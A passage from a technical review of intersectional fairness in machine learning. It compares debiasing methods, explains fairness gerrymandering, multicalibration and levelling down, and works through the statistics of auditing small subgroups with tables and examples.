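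The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Before treatment, the approval-rate gap was 47 points on COMPAS, with its three attributes, and 7 points on the missed-payments data. Without COMPAS, the average starting gap would have been 14 points instead of 19.5.

FairHOME makes copies of each person's record with every other combination of protected attributes, runs the model on all of them, and takes a majority vote. Two people who differ only in race and sex produce the same set of records, so they get the same decision. The 11.6-point gap that remains must therefore come from other inputs that differ between the cells, such as occupation or prior arrests. It also follows that a good part of the original gap came from the models' direct use of race, sex and age.

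The second comparison reuses all five datasets and the same four types of model, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. But three papers, including Kobayashi and Nakao's, now report bad results for adversarial debiasing. Poor settings may explain some of this, because adversarial debiasing diverges easily, as Zhang and colleagues warned, and Kobayashi and Nakao did not tune it. Someone who runs the toolkit's version with its default settings could still get similar results.

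### Would the treated models pass the single-attribute tests?

A gap by sex or by race alone cannot exceed the largest gap between groups defined by both, so if that largest gap is 17 points, the single-attribute gaps could be anywhere from 0 to 17 points. An ordinary audit would catch a single-attribute gap of 15 points. If the gaps by sex and by race were both 0, the audit would miss the unfairness between the combined groups, a problem called fairness gerrymandering.

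We can work out what the perfect case would look like. Suppose a model trained on Adult has exactly equal approval rates by race and by sex, and a 17-point gap between cells. Using the dataset's group sizes, the cells would have to differ from the overall approval rate as follows:

| Cell | Share of dataset | Distance from overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | −1.0 points |
| White women | 26% | +2.2 points |
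| Non-white men | 8% | +7.3 points |
| Non-white women | 6% | −9.7 points |

The model would have to approve non-white men about 8 points more often than white men. A clumsy correction could conceivably do this, but the pattern is distinctive, and anyone who published the four approval rates would notice it. The widest gap would also be between non-white men and non-white women, who share a racial category. With two attributes of two values each, exact cancellation always puts the widest gap between groups that share one of those values.

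*MIFair* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Before its method had any effect, the widest gaps were between subgroups that shared no attribute value, as happens when disadvantages compound. Single-attribute gaps are usually visible in that case too. This finding describes untreated models, though, and a correction could still leave gaps that cancel out when each attribute is measured separately.

The standard methods may also not reliably achieve fairness even on the attribute they target. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested 17 methods, each correcting for one attribute, and found that fairness improved significantly in only 46% of scenarios. Fairness and performance both got worse in 25%.

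Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reports similar trouble with group-specific cut-offs of the kind Hardt and colleagues proposed. The tests covered criminal justice, lending, education and healthcare, among other fields, with one protected attribute per dataset. The method narrowed the approval-rate gap in nine of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four cases where it started below 5 points. Some of the treated models still had gaps of 10 points or more, and 10 points is the limit many researchers treat as acceptable.

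Each of the five failures among the large gaps became a success when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on separate data. So a model can miss its target because a few people in a tiny racial group swing the result, or because the cut-offs fit the training data too closely. Both problems would be worse for cells, which are smaller still.

Traditional fairness measures can fail to detect a disparity. Narla cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data to equalise base rates. The result seemed to reach parity on traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

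Chen and colleagues checked single attributes as well as cells for FairHOME and FairMask. FairHOME significantly improved fairness on single attributes in 120 of 156 scenarios and worsened it in 3, while FairMask significantly improved it in 107 and worsened it in 4. On average, fairness by race, by sex and across the cells moved in the same direction. But these are again counts of improvements, and the paper has no such counts for reweighting, adversarial debiasing or equalised-odds post-processing.

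### Language models with gender bias removed

Language models allow a different test, because researchers often remove gender bias from a model's representation of text before anyone trains a classifier on it. In *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022) checked the resulting classifiers for bias at the intersections. They used ten classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and predicting from people's writing how good they are with numbers. Each dataset included the writers' gender and up to four other attributes (race, age, education and income).

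Lalor and colleagues' main measure takes the ratio of positive predictions between a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one, then divides it by the same ratio in the labels. A score of 1 means that the model neither adds to nor reduces the difference already in the data. For gender alone, classifiers built on a debiased version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, scored between 0.91 and 1.19 on all ten tasks. These scores are within the 0.8 to 1.2 range that they treat as acceptable.

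The results spread out as they added attributes:

| Task (debiased BERT) | Gender alone | All available attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with numbers | 1.19 | 3.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| Health literacy | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Trust in doctors | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Five of the ten tasks ended up outside the acceptable range. The hate speech task was within the range on this measure, but its largest gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate grew from 4 points for gender alone to 17 for gender, race and age together.

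Debiasing did not produce the model's fairness by gender. Ordinary BERT already scored between 0.86 and 1.21 on the same tasks, so there was little to correct. The scores at the intersections hardly changed either (for skill with numbers, 3.23 before debiasing and 3.04 after). This is the first of two problems with reading the results as the pattern the critics describe, in which a model is fair by gender and unfair at the intersections.

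Second, Lalor and colleagues report only gender on its own. A ratio of 3.04 for a group defined by gender, race, age, education and income might come mostly from education, in which case a check by education alone would reveal the disparity. The results show that fairness by gender doesn't guarantee fairness for groups defined by gender and several other attributes, but not that a model can pass on every attribute separately and still fail where they cross.

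The results here also depend on which groups are compared. Lalor and colleagues compare each disadvantaged intersectional group with its complete opposite, such as older women with younger men. This suits disadvantages that compound, but it would show no disparity in the toy classifier, which rejects all Black women and all white men.

*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) tested ways to remove several biases at once from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Adding or averaging the directions associated with gender and race, and then removing the result, left more intersectional bias than no treatment. Combining the directions nonlinearly reduced this bias. However, the test measured associations between words, and changes in those may not carry over to decisions about people.

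### Shown and inferred

The arithmetic of the 80/20 dataset shows that these three families of methods can produce fairness gerrymandering. The 2019 experiment also provides direct evidence of it for the reductions method, at least on training data. For reweighting, adversarial debiasing and equalised-odds post-processing, the comparisons above show that large gaps between cells often remain after treatment, but it is an inference that the same models were fair by race and by sex.

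The inference is weaker than it looks, because neither design tests a model that meets separate fairness requirements for race and for sex. An algorithm that corrects only for sex is not designed to equalise outcomes by race. An algorithm that receives both attributes together may adjust the cells directly, as reweighting can. The missing experiment would impose the two requirements separately, confirm on new data that the model meets both, and report the rate for every cell. Much of the work is already done, because Chen and colleagues have released their code and data.

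Surveys tend to skip this step, as Popoola and Sheppard do in the passage discussed earlier. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) says Subramanian and colleagues showed that methods based on separate attributes are prone to gerrymandering. But in Subramanian and colleagues' test on occupations, constraining each attribute separately did at least as well as any alternative.

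| Study | Groups the algorithm received | Were the single-attribute criteria met? | Gap left between cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and Nakao | One attribute | Not reported | On charts only; larger than with their own method in every setting |
| Chen and colleagues, 11 methods | One attribute | Not reported; the other attribute often got worse | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues, 11 methods | Both attributes | Not reported | Changes only: about 3 to 4 points smaller with reweighting and equalised-odds post-processing |
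| Chen and colleagues, FairHOME | All protected attributes | Not reported for the three families | Approval rates: 17.0 points (reweighting), 21.5 (adversarial), 15.3 (equalised odds) |
| Morina and colleagues | Cells | Only to within the same loose limit | False positive rates may differ by a factor of 8.6 |
| Narla | One attribute | Often not | Not applicable: one attribute per dataset |
| Lalor and colleagues | Gender, in the text representation | Yes for gender, but mostly before debiasing too; others not reported | Ratios from 0.64 to 3.04; five of ten tasks outside 0.8 to 1.2 |

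## Does giving the algorithm the intersectional groups solve the problem?

Standard methods that are given race and sex together often leave large gaps between intersectional groups. Other algorithms try to treat a long list of overlapping subgroups alike. They can detect disparities that separate checks by race and by sex miss, and would reject the toy classifier. Whether the subgroups benefit depends on how much data each one has and how the algorithm measures improvement.

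### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between two programs. The learner chooses a classifier and the auditor chooses a subgroup. Suppose the classifier flags defendants as likely to reoffend, so that a false positive is a person it flags who would not have reoffended. The version they ran repeats these steps:

1. The auditor examines an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far and names the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap in false positive rates. If no gap exceeds the permitted level γ, it names none.
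2. The algorithm puts a penalty of fixed size C on that subgroup's gap and averages the penalties over all rounds. This gives each subgroup a weight λ, which is larger the more often the auditor has named it.
3. The learner trains a new classifier that minimises ordinary errors plus the weighted gaps.
4. The new classifier joins the mixture.

The penalties work by changing the cost of individual mistakes. Suppose the auditor has named one subgroup because its false positive rate is too high, and let p be its share of the people who would not reoffend. Missing a reoffender still costs 1, but the cost of a false positive now depends on the person:

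- inside the subgroup: 1 + λ(1 − p)
- outside the subgroup: 1 − λp

If p is 20% and λ is 1, a false positive carries a penalty of 1.8 inside the subgroup and 0.8 outside it. The learner therefore flags people in the subgroup more cautiously and everyone else more freely. If λ were 10, the penalties would be 9 and −1, so wrongly flagging people outside the subgroup would reduce the learner's total penalty. The objective does not distinguish between helping the subgroup and harming everyone else.

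The final product is the whole mixture. As in the reductions method, the system draws one classifier from it at random for each person. A mixture can be fair even if its members are not. For example, the toy classifier and its mirror image, which approves only Black women and white men, are each as unfair as possible, but tossing a coin between them for each applicant gives everyone a 50% chance of approval. A lender who tossed the coin once and used the result for all applicants would lose that fairness.

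Kearns and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version, in which the learner adds random noise to its costs, comes close to the most accurate fair mixture within a fixed number of rounds. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 66 billion rounds. The proof also assumes that both programs solve their problems exactly, which is computationally hard for the auditor in the worst case. The simpler version is proved to converge only as the number of rounds grows without limit.

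Kearns and colleagues tried the simpler version on Communities and Crime, with C set to 10. At that setting, the upper limit their theorem places on the violation is at least 0.1 above γ. This is several times the violation of their least constrained models, so the guarantee was not useful. The measured violations nevertheless mostly settled near γ, and most runs had roughly converged after 8,000 rounds. The best models ranged from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to about 21% error with no measured violation. Always predicting low crime gives about 30% error, so removing all measured unfairness halved the classifier's advantage over that rule. They measured all of this on the training records.

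### A separate cut-off for each cell

Yang and colleagues studied the most accurate classifier that satisfies fairness constraints on overlapping groups, such as women, Black people and Black women. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this classifier weighs errors differently for each combination of race and sex, with some random mixing. This holds even if the constraints apply only to the larger groups.

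Their algorithm, GroupFair, has a fast version that estimates each person's probability of having the favourable label once and then adjusts only the decision rule. For statistical parity in a yes-or-no decision, the rule reduces to approving a person whose estimated probability exceeds

1/2 + 1/2 × Σ_g λ_g × (1[person is in g] / π_g − 1)

Here π_g is group g's share of the population, and 1[person is in g] is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The weight λ_g is negative if the group's approval rate is too low. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights based on the remaining gaps and averages the resulting classifiers.

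Suppose women are half the applicants, Black people are a quarter, and race and sex are independent. Giving women and Black people a weight of −0.1 each produces the first column of cut-offs below. The second column adds a weight of −0.02 for Black women, who are an eighth of the applicants.

| Cell | Weights for women and for Black people | Extra weight for Black women |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.60 | 0.61 |
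| White women | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Black men | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Black women | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With separate weights for race and sex, being Black lowers the cut-off by 0.20 for both men and women. The extra weight allows a correction specifically for Black women. This weight is small, but the formula divides it by the group's share of the population, so it moves their cut-off by 0.07. The same division makes the cut-offs for very small groups sensitive to errors in the data.

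Yang and colleagues compared the training times of GroupFair and the Kearns algorithm, using all groups defined by one or more attributes. The fast version of GroupFair took 13 seconds instead of 822 on German credit data, 18 instead of 1,674 on Law School, and 700 instead of 2,214 on Adult. The speedup on Adult is well short of the "1-2 orders of magnitude" stated in the paper's text. The two algorithms achieved roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. GroupFair lists all the groups in advance instead of searching for the worst one, so it suits problems where that list is manageable.

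When Yang and colleagues constrained only the marginal groups, the fast version of the algorithm broke its fairness limits on new data more often than a slower version that retrains in every round. They suggest that errors in the estimated probabilities may be the cause. Their theoretical guarantees also weaken as the smallest group shrinks.

### Multicalibration

In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues set a requirement for scores instead of decisions. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay. Multicalibration requires this at every score level within each of a large family of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues describe it as the calibration counterpart of their own definitions.

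The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than a set tolerance. It then shifts those people's scores by the difference and searches again. For example, if 60% of Black women with a score of 0.45 repay, it raises their scores by 0.15. It skips any subgroup and score level with too few people to estimate the average outcome.

Correcting one group's scores can disturb those of another group that overlaps with it, but the process must end, because every correction reduces the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. The reduction is the share of people affected times the square of the shift in their scores. If 5% of the population are Black women with a score of 0.45, shifting their scores by 0.15 to correct them reduces the error by 0.05 × 0.15² ≈ 0.0011. If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the average squared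 error is 0.25. If each correction then affects at least 5% of people and shifts their scores by at least 0.05, there can be at most 2,000 corrections.

Multicalibration prevents a model from systematically underestimating a subgroup, but it doesn't equalise approval rates. In the 80/20 dataset, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated by race and by sex. Multicalibration over the four intersectional groups would change the scores to 0.8 for Black men and white women and 0.2 for Black women and white men. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would then refuse every Black woman, as the toy classifier does. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the labels.

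### Newer methods and small subgroups

Three recent methods approach the problem of many groups in different ways, and all three have results on new data.

Lee and colleagues add a fairness penalty to ordinary training. The penalty uses distance covariance, which compares how far apart two people's predictions are with how far apart their protected attributes are, over all pairs of people. It is zero only if predictions and attributes are independent. It works for continuous attributes such as age, so training doesn't require age bands. To cover intersections, they join each person's attributes into a single list and measure distances between the lists.

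They also tried a penalty called joint distance covariance, which counts associations among the protected attributes themselves. Age and ethnicity are associated in COMPAS, and changing the predictions cannot remove that association. Once the penalty became strong, increasing it further no longer reliably improved fairness.

The table shows results on test data for the penalty that joins the attributes. Unfairness is measured as the share of variation in predictions that comes from differences between subgroup averages.

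| | COMPAS | Motor insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | Sex, ethnicity, age | Sex, region |
| Unfairness without the penalty | 25.0% | 8.1% |
| Unfairness with the penalty | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| Loss of accuracy | 66.3% correct, down to 63.2% | Prediction error up 0.8% |

In COMPAS, disparities remained among the youngest and oldest people in some subgroups. Lee and colleagues think small numbers are the likely reason, since the training set had only about 5,000 people, 71 of them over 65. The insurance data had 100,000 policies and only 20 cells. But they also chose a stronger fairness setting for insurance, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of having more data.

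Němeček and colleagues impose a hard limit on unfairness instead of a penalty. They use mixed-integer optimisation, which handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as yes-or-no decisions. One of their five census datasets has 56 million possible subgroups, far too many to constrain one by one. Their program therefore starts with no subgroup constraints. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, it searches for a subgroup that exceeds the limit and adds a constraint for that subgroup. It never needed more than 47 constraints.

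They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 records per dataset and tested them on another 10,000. They limited the size-weighted gap in false positive rates to 0.01, or 0.005 on one dataset. The classifiers met this limit almost exactly on the training data. On the test data, the gap was mostly less than 1.5 times the limit, and the loss of accuracy was modest. On the dataset with 56 million subgroups, the Kearns algorithm exceeded the limit even in training.

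Because the gaps are weighted by size, a limit of 0.01 cannot protect a subgroup with 100 or fewer of the 10,000 training records. Ignoring such small groups probably helped the constraints hold on new data.

Kim and colleagues leave out cells below a minimum size but cover every group defined by one or two attributes. Their method uses a single adversary that tries to predict a weighted combination of all the group memberships from the model's output, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the measured unfairness. Almost all the weight went to one group, so the adversary did much the same job as the Kearns auditor.

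In theory, small groups make fairness harder to measure than a large number of groups does. Part of the possible measurement error grows with √(log(2nM)/m), where n is the number of people, M is the number of groups and m is the size of the smallest group or its complement. With 10,000 people, going from 100 groups to 10,000 increases this term by only 15%, while reducing the smallest group from 1,000 people to 100 more than triples it.

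On Communities and Crime, the method achieved better marginal fairness than a penalty based on the Kearns approach, but Kim and colleagues don't report an advantage in subgroup fairness. When they sorted the subgroups by size, the large ones stayed fair, but fairness for the small ones was not guaranteed, even with a low minimum size. Significance-aware training is an alternative to a minimum size that accounts for whether a gap could be due to chance.

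### When finer groups make things worse

Identifying Black women as a group in the training data might seem certain to help an algorithm protect them. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested a similar assumption on California census records with five algorithms: a form of reweighting, the reductions method, a training penalty from Foulds and colleagues, GroupFair and the Kearns algorithm.

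In one experiment, researchers trained the algorithms with Asian and Pacific Islander residents as one group, two groups or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. In each case, they measured the largest gap in true positive rates among the finest groups. Training on those finest groups did not always give the smallest gap. For predicting long commutes, the smallest gap was 3 points, from the Kearns algorithm trained with only two groups. Each of the finest groups had at least 300 members, so the problem isn't confined to groups of a few dozen.

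Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from pooling their data. The experiment divided one racial category and did not cross race with sex, but the same explanations could apply to groups defined by both.

In another experiment, they did test models on an intersectional group. They trained each model on a single group, with the same amount of data for every group, and tested it on Black women. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in percent. Each is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the positive label above a random person without it, so 50 is no better than guessing.

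| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Long commute | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

For income, data on any of the groups worked about equally well. For public health coverage, a suitable mix of data on white women and Black men recovered most of the performance the model lost without data on Black women. For commuting, even the best mix fell short, although the results were noisy. So the value of treating Black women as a separate group depends on the task, and even researchers who know the subject well may not be able to predict it.

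Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, extended the question to image and text classification. They varied the groups they gave to several mitigation methods, using coarse, fine, intersectional and deliberately noisy definitions. Some choices produced worse results than no mitigation. They also found that the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups can be to train on a different set.

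Their theoretical explanation concerns how close a method can bring biased training data to unbiased data. Reweighting changes how much each group counts, but not the mix of people within it. It can therefore remove a misleading pattern only if the groups separate the people who fit the pattern from those who don't.

Suppose a program that diagnoses skin cancer relies on whether a photograph contains a ruler, because doctors more often measure suspicious moles. In the training data, this shortcut gives the right answer for 60% of the women and 95% of the men, and 90% of the photographs are of women, so it works 63.5% of the time overall. If the developers notice that the program treats men and women differently and weight the sexes equally, that figure rises to 77.5%, and training favours the shortcut more than before. Balancing the four combinations of ruler and diagnosis would remove the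 shortcut's value, even though these are not groups that anyone set out to protect.

### Levelling down

Even when an algorithm has the right groups and enough data, it can close a gap by making the better-treated groups worse off, which researchers call levelling down. The table shows true positive rates in a lending example where each cell has 100 people who would repay.

| Cell | Original model | Model A | Model B |
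|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90% | 55% | 90% |
| White women | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| Black men | 75% | 55% | 76% |
| Black women | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| Largest gap | 30 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Lowest rate | 60% | 55% | 70% |

If we judge fairness by the largest gap between groups, Model A is perfect and Model B is still quite unfair. But Model A refuses 85 more good borrowers than the original, including five more Black women. Model B approves 11 more good borrowers than the original and refuses none that the original would have approved.

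*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that combines how badly groups fare in absolute terms with how far apart they are, and used it to compare several popular training methods. None improved on a simple baseline. Older measures had shown progress because the methods performed worse for the best-treated groups, not because they performed better for the worst-treated group.

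One reply is to maximise the lowest group rate, or equivalently minimise the highest group error, instead of minimising the gap between groups. In the table, this objective ranks Model B first and Model A last. Making a well-treated group worse off does not improve the score unless it helps the worst-treated group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) developed algorithms for this objective in *Minimax Group Fairness* and found cases where it was clearly preferable to equalising errors.

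Maximising the lowest group's rate makes sense only for a statistic that reflects good decisions, such as the true positive rate. If the objective were applied to approval rates, the algorithm would approve everyone. The objective permits large gaps between groups when the lowest rate cannot be raised, so it will not satisfy people who think equal rates matter in themselves. It also doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because the lowest of many rates may belong to a tiny group and be low only by chance.

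### When training on cells is worthwhile

The case for training on cells is strongest when there are two or three attributes with few values each, and every cell has enough people with each label. The insurance data come close to this, with about 4,000 training policies per cell on average. Communities and Crime has fewer than two records per cell on average, so a method that equalised all its cells in training would mostly be fitting noise.

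Developers can test which groups to use by training one model with no fairness correction, one with marginal groups and one with cells, then choosing between them on data that none of the models has seen. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating on the finest groups possible, even if the training groups were coarser. They also expect post-processing to tolerate finer groups better than other methods, because it usually learns only one or two numbers per group. A final test on fresh data should report each cell's rate before and after the correction, since readers cannot tell Model A from Model B by the gap alone.

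## How small a subgroup can a dataset speak about?

Suppose a subgroup contains 50 people and the classifier approves 25 of them. If those 50 are a random sample of the people it will be used on, the measured rate of 50% has a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate) of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

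The largest gap between cells is noisier still, because an auditor who reports it has picked the cells whose measured rates chance has pushed furthest up and furthest down. With 16 such cells and a true rate of 50% in all of them, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 3.53 standard errors on average, or 25 percentage points, even though the classifier is perfectly fair.

| People per cell | 95% margin for one cell | Expected largest gap, 4 fair cells | Expected largest gap, 16 fair cells |
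|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 14.6 points | 25.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many people. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, citing earlier research, that noise also inflates real gaps. The expected gap grows with the number of cells, so a study that adds attributes will tend to find more unfairness even if there is none. This could explain some of the growth from 4 to 17 points that Lalor and colleagues saw on hate speech.

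These margins apply to estimates of how the classifier treats people in general. If the 50 were everyone who applied, their approval rate has no margin of error.

### How quickly cells shrink

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each cell of the Adult census dataset as they added attributes:

| Attributes crossed | Median cell | Smallest cell |
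|---|---|---|
| Sex | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Sex, nationality (US or other) | 5,195 | 963 |
| Sex, nationality, race | 172 | 5 |

True positive rates are estimated from even less data, because they include only people with the favourable label. About a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so a typical cell of 172 people would contain about 43 high earners.

Himmelreich and colleagues estimate that a European audit might need 2,592 cells, one for each combination of 12 nationalities or localities, nine ethnic backgrounds, one attribute with three values and three attributes with two values each. Having 50 people in each cell would require about 130,000 people, even if they were spread evenly.

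An auditor who tests each cell separately will also raise false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 16 independent tests of a fair classifier have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and testing 2,592 cells would produce about 130.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 16 cells, the gap that counts as significant in a cell of 50 rises from 14 points to 21, so the auditor misses more real disparities. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, instead of the chance of any false alarm. It ranks the p-values (each the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/16. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.05, it flags three cells where Bonferroni flags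 one.

No correction helps if the auditor can choose any group after seeing the results. As Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. The auditor therefore has to choose a simple family of groups in advance.

### What a size-adaptive test can detect

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test whether a cell's approval rate differs from everyone else's, using a different method when data are scarce. For large cells they divide the gap by its standard error:

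standard error² = r(1 − r)/n + r′(1 − r′)/n′

Here r and n are the cell's approval rate and size, and r′ and n′ are those of everyone else. A gap of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as a disparity.

This formula fails badly in tiny cells. If a classifier refuses both members of a cell of two, r is 0 and so is the first term, as though the cell's true rate were known exactly. So when there are fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 refusals, inside the cell or outside it, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method. They start by treating every approval rate as equally likely, update on the data, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the plausible gaps.

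They compared the two methods on a classifier that predicts high incomes on Adult. The intervals are in percentage points:

| Group | People | Large-sample formula | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
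| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For a subgroup of only two people, the large-sample formula gives a disparity of 20 points with a margin of error of less than one point. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times, gives the same false precision. The Bayesian interval reflects the uncertainty better, but its starting assumption isn't neutral. That assumption turns zero out of two into an estimated rate of 25%, which is above the rate of about 20% for everyone else.

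The same paper works out the smallest disparity that a test at the 5% level can detect. If the classifier refuses half of all applicants, a cell of ten people needs at least nine refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If it refuses 30%, the cell needs at least six. If it refuses 90%, a cell of fewer than 35 people cannot show a significant disadvantage even if the classifier refuses everyone in it.

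Those limits apply to the *measured* gap. A true gap at the limit will reach significance only about half the time. For a test to detect the gap four times in five, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. When everyone else's approval rate is 50%, that means 20 percentage points in a cell of 50, or 4.4 points in a cell of 1,000.

In large groups, the test can flag gaps that common practice misses. Ferrara and colleagues found groups in the Adult dataset whose gaps were too small for a fixed 10-point threshold to flag, but far too consistent to be chance. The test judges one group at a time, so an auditor checking many groups still needs to correct for multiple testing.

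### Borrowing strength from other cells

Another approach is to estimate a small cell's rate partly from other people's data. The crudest version adds a constant α to both the approval count and the refusal count in every cell. This prevents rates of exactly zero, which would make the ratio between two cells infinite. But Molina and Loiseau warn that when data are scarce, α largely determines the answer. An empty cell gets a rate of 50%, which is unlikely to be the highest or the lowest, so a badly treated group with nobody in the sample does not affect the score.

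Foulds and colleagues propose a better method, hierarchical logistic regression. It first predicts each cell's approval rate by adding up the separate effects of race, sex and so on. It then adjusts that prediction as far as the cell's own data justify.

As a simplified example, suppose the separate effects of race and sex predict a rate of 50% for Black women, the measured rate is 20%, and subgroups typically deviate from such predictions by 5 percentage points. The estimate is a weighted average of the predicted and measured rates. The weight on the measured rate is 5²/(5² + standard error²), with the standard error in percentage points. With 20 Black women in the data, the standard error is 8.9 points, the weight is 0.24 and the estimate is 43%. With 500, the weight is 0.89 and the estimate is 23%.

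So the method assumes that crossed groups mostly resemble what their separate attributes predict, and fairness gerrymandering is the case where they don't. If many crossed groups deviate from the prediction, the model can learn that deviations are large and will smooth less. But it will tend to smooth away an unusual disparity in a single small group.

The assumption seems reasonable on real data. Foulds and colleagues estimated ε, the logarithm of the worst ratio between cells, from 1% of each dataset and compared the result with a consensus estimate from the full dataset.

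| Average error in ε | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Adding a constant | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Separate effects only (Bayesian) | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.34 | 0.39 |

An error of 2.11 means the worst ratio is wrong by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.34 by a factor of 1.4. On COMPAS, the model that allowed no deviations did best, which suggests either that race and sex interacted little there or that 1% of the data was too little to detect the interaction.

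A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of cell rates. In tests where the true ε was known, averaging each cell's rate across the sets and then computing ε gave more accurate estimates than computing ε for every set and then summarising the results. The second method brings back the original problem, because each set has some cells whose rates are too high or too low by chance.

### Penalising only the part of a gap that is not noise

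The tests so far give a yes or no for each cell. A newer measure, *significant excess*, also reflects how large the disparity is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines it as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 5 to 25 has an excess of 5 points. If the interval for the same gap runs from −2 to 32, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero. Averaging the excess over all subgroups gives a single score for a model.

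The paper also builds the idea into training, with a method called SAFER. Leaving out some smoothing, it adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

average over subgroups of max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error)

A 15-point gap with a standard error of 10 points adds nothing, while the same gap with a standard error of 3 points adds 9.1 points. SAFER derives the standard error from a likelihood-ratio test, which avoids the failure in tiny cells described above. It also holds the standard error fixed within each training step, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making a gap more uncertain instead of smaller. A small extra term still penalises gaps below the threshold.

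The experiments compared SAFER with an ordinary penalty on squared gaps in true positive rates. For each method, the table shows the most accurate model that was meant to at least halve the average excess on test data. Log loss measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Training records | Subgroups | Excess before | Excess with SAFER | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, ordinary penalty |
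|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 500 | 32 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwanese credit | 15,000 | 285 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US health coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER was the most accurate on all five datasets, though its lead was small on every dataset except Adult. The ordinary penalty's COMPAS model just missed the target, with an excess of 6.6 points. Adversarial debiasing never halved the excess, and the reductions method did so on only two datasets, with a large loss of accuracy. However, those two methods did not both use the same type of model as SAFER, and the comparison uses the measure that SAFER's penalty approximates.

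The German data give the strongest evidence for ignoring gaps that could be noise. Before any correction, an average of only 0.3 of the 31 subgroups in the test data had a significant disparity, so the gaps were probably not real. With the significance threshold removed and the penalty set high, training to close them raised log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is no better than giving everyone a 50% probability.

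In artificial data with a known 15-point gap, the gap was significant in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had five people with the favourable label, 52% with 30, and 95% with 120. As the paper acknowledges, the threshold means that SAFER will usually leave a real and serious disparity almost unchanged in the smallest groups.

### Should small groups count for less?

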